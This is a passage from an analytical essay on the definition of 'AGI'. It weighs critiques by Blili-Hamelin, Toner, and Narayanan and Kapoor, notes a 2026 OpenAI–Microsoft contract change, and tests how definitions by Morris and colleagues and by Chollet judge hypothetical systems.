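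The other traps are weak science, hidden value judgments, goals that spread through luck or financial incentives, and the exclusion of people whom the technology will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider group of people. They credit Morris and colleagues with trying to write a better definition, but argue that the words "intelligence" and "general" would attract hype however carefully they were defined, and that a single grand goal would still draw attention away from other goals. This is a good reason not to organize a whole field around AGI, but a weaker reason to give up definitions, since a precise one makes inflated claims easier to refute.

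In a 2026 essay, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues more directly against the term "AGI." She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. When every AI system was narrow, the term was a clear enough label for something very different. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so the term no longer indicates a direction. Three people may think they are discussing the same thing when one means a chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilization without people, and the third a conscious copy of the human brain.

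Toner would replace the term "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as people do, or no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These would make it easier to decide whether an oracle qualifies. An oracle that depends on people to run its power stations isn't self-sufficient, and one that designs experiments for human assistants to run hasn't fully automated research. The adaptability milestone, however, would revive the dispute over memory and practice.

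OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies with the most money at stake, have reduced their dependence on the term AGI. Aguilera Briones reports that an amendment in April 2026 ended the link between technological milestones and the remaining payments between them. The companies didn't explain the change, so it doesn't prove that they found AGI impossible to define, but it removes one reason to argue about when AGI arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the date matters much. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their view that AGI isn't a threshold anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period.

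One possible reply to Toner is that even if the boundary of AGI is vague, people who disagree about which systems qualify could still agree on which changes bring a system closer. The four test cases give this reply some support. Giving the memoryless predictor a lasting memory improves its verdict under most definitions in the table and worsens it under none. The same is true of putting the trained predictor in a loop.

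Morris and colleagues would disagree with Chollet about some changes. Suppose developers give a system ten million practice problems for each of the world's professions, and its performance rises. Morris and colleagues would move it up their scale. Under Chollet's formula, the new skills would count for little because the system needed so much practice to learn them. The term "AGI" can therefore roughly indicate whether adding a missing ability is progress, but it is little help in choosing between broader skill and faster learning.
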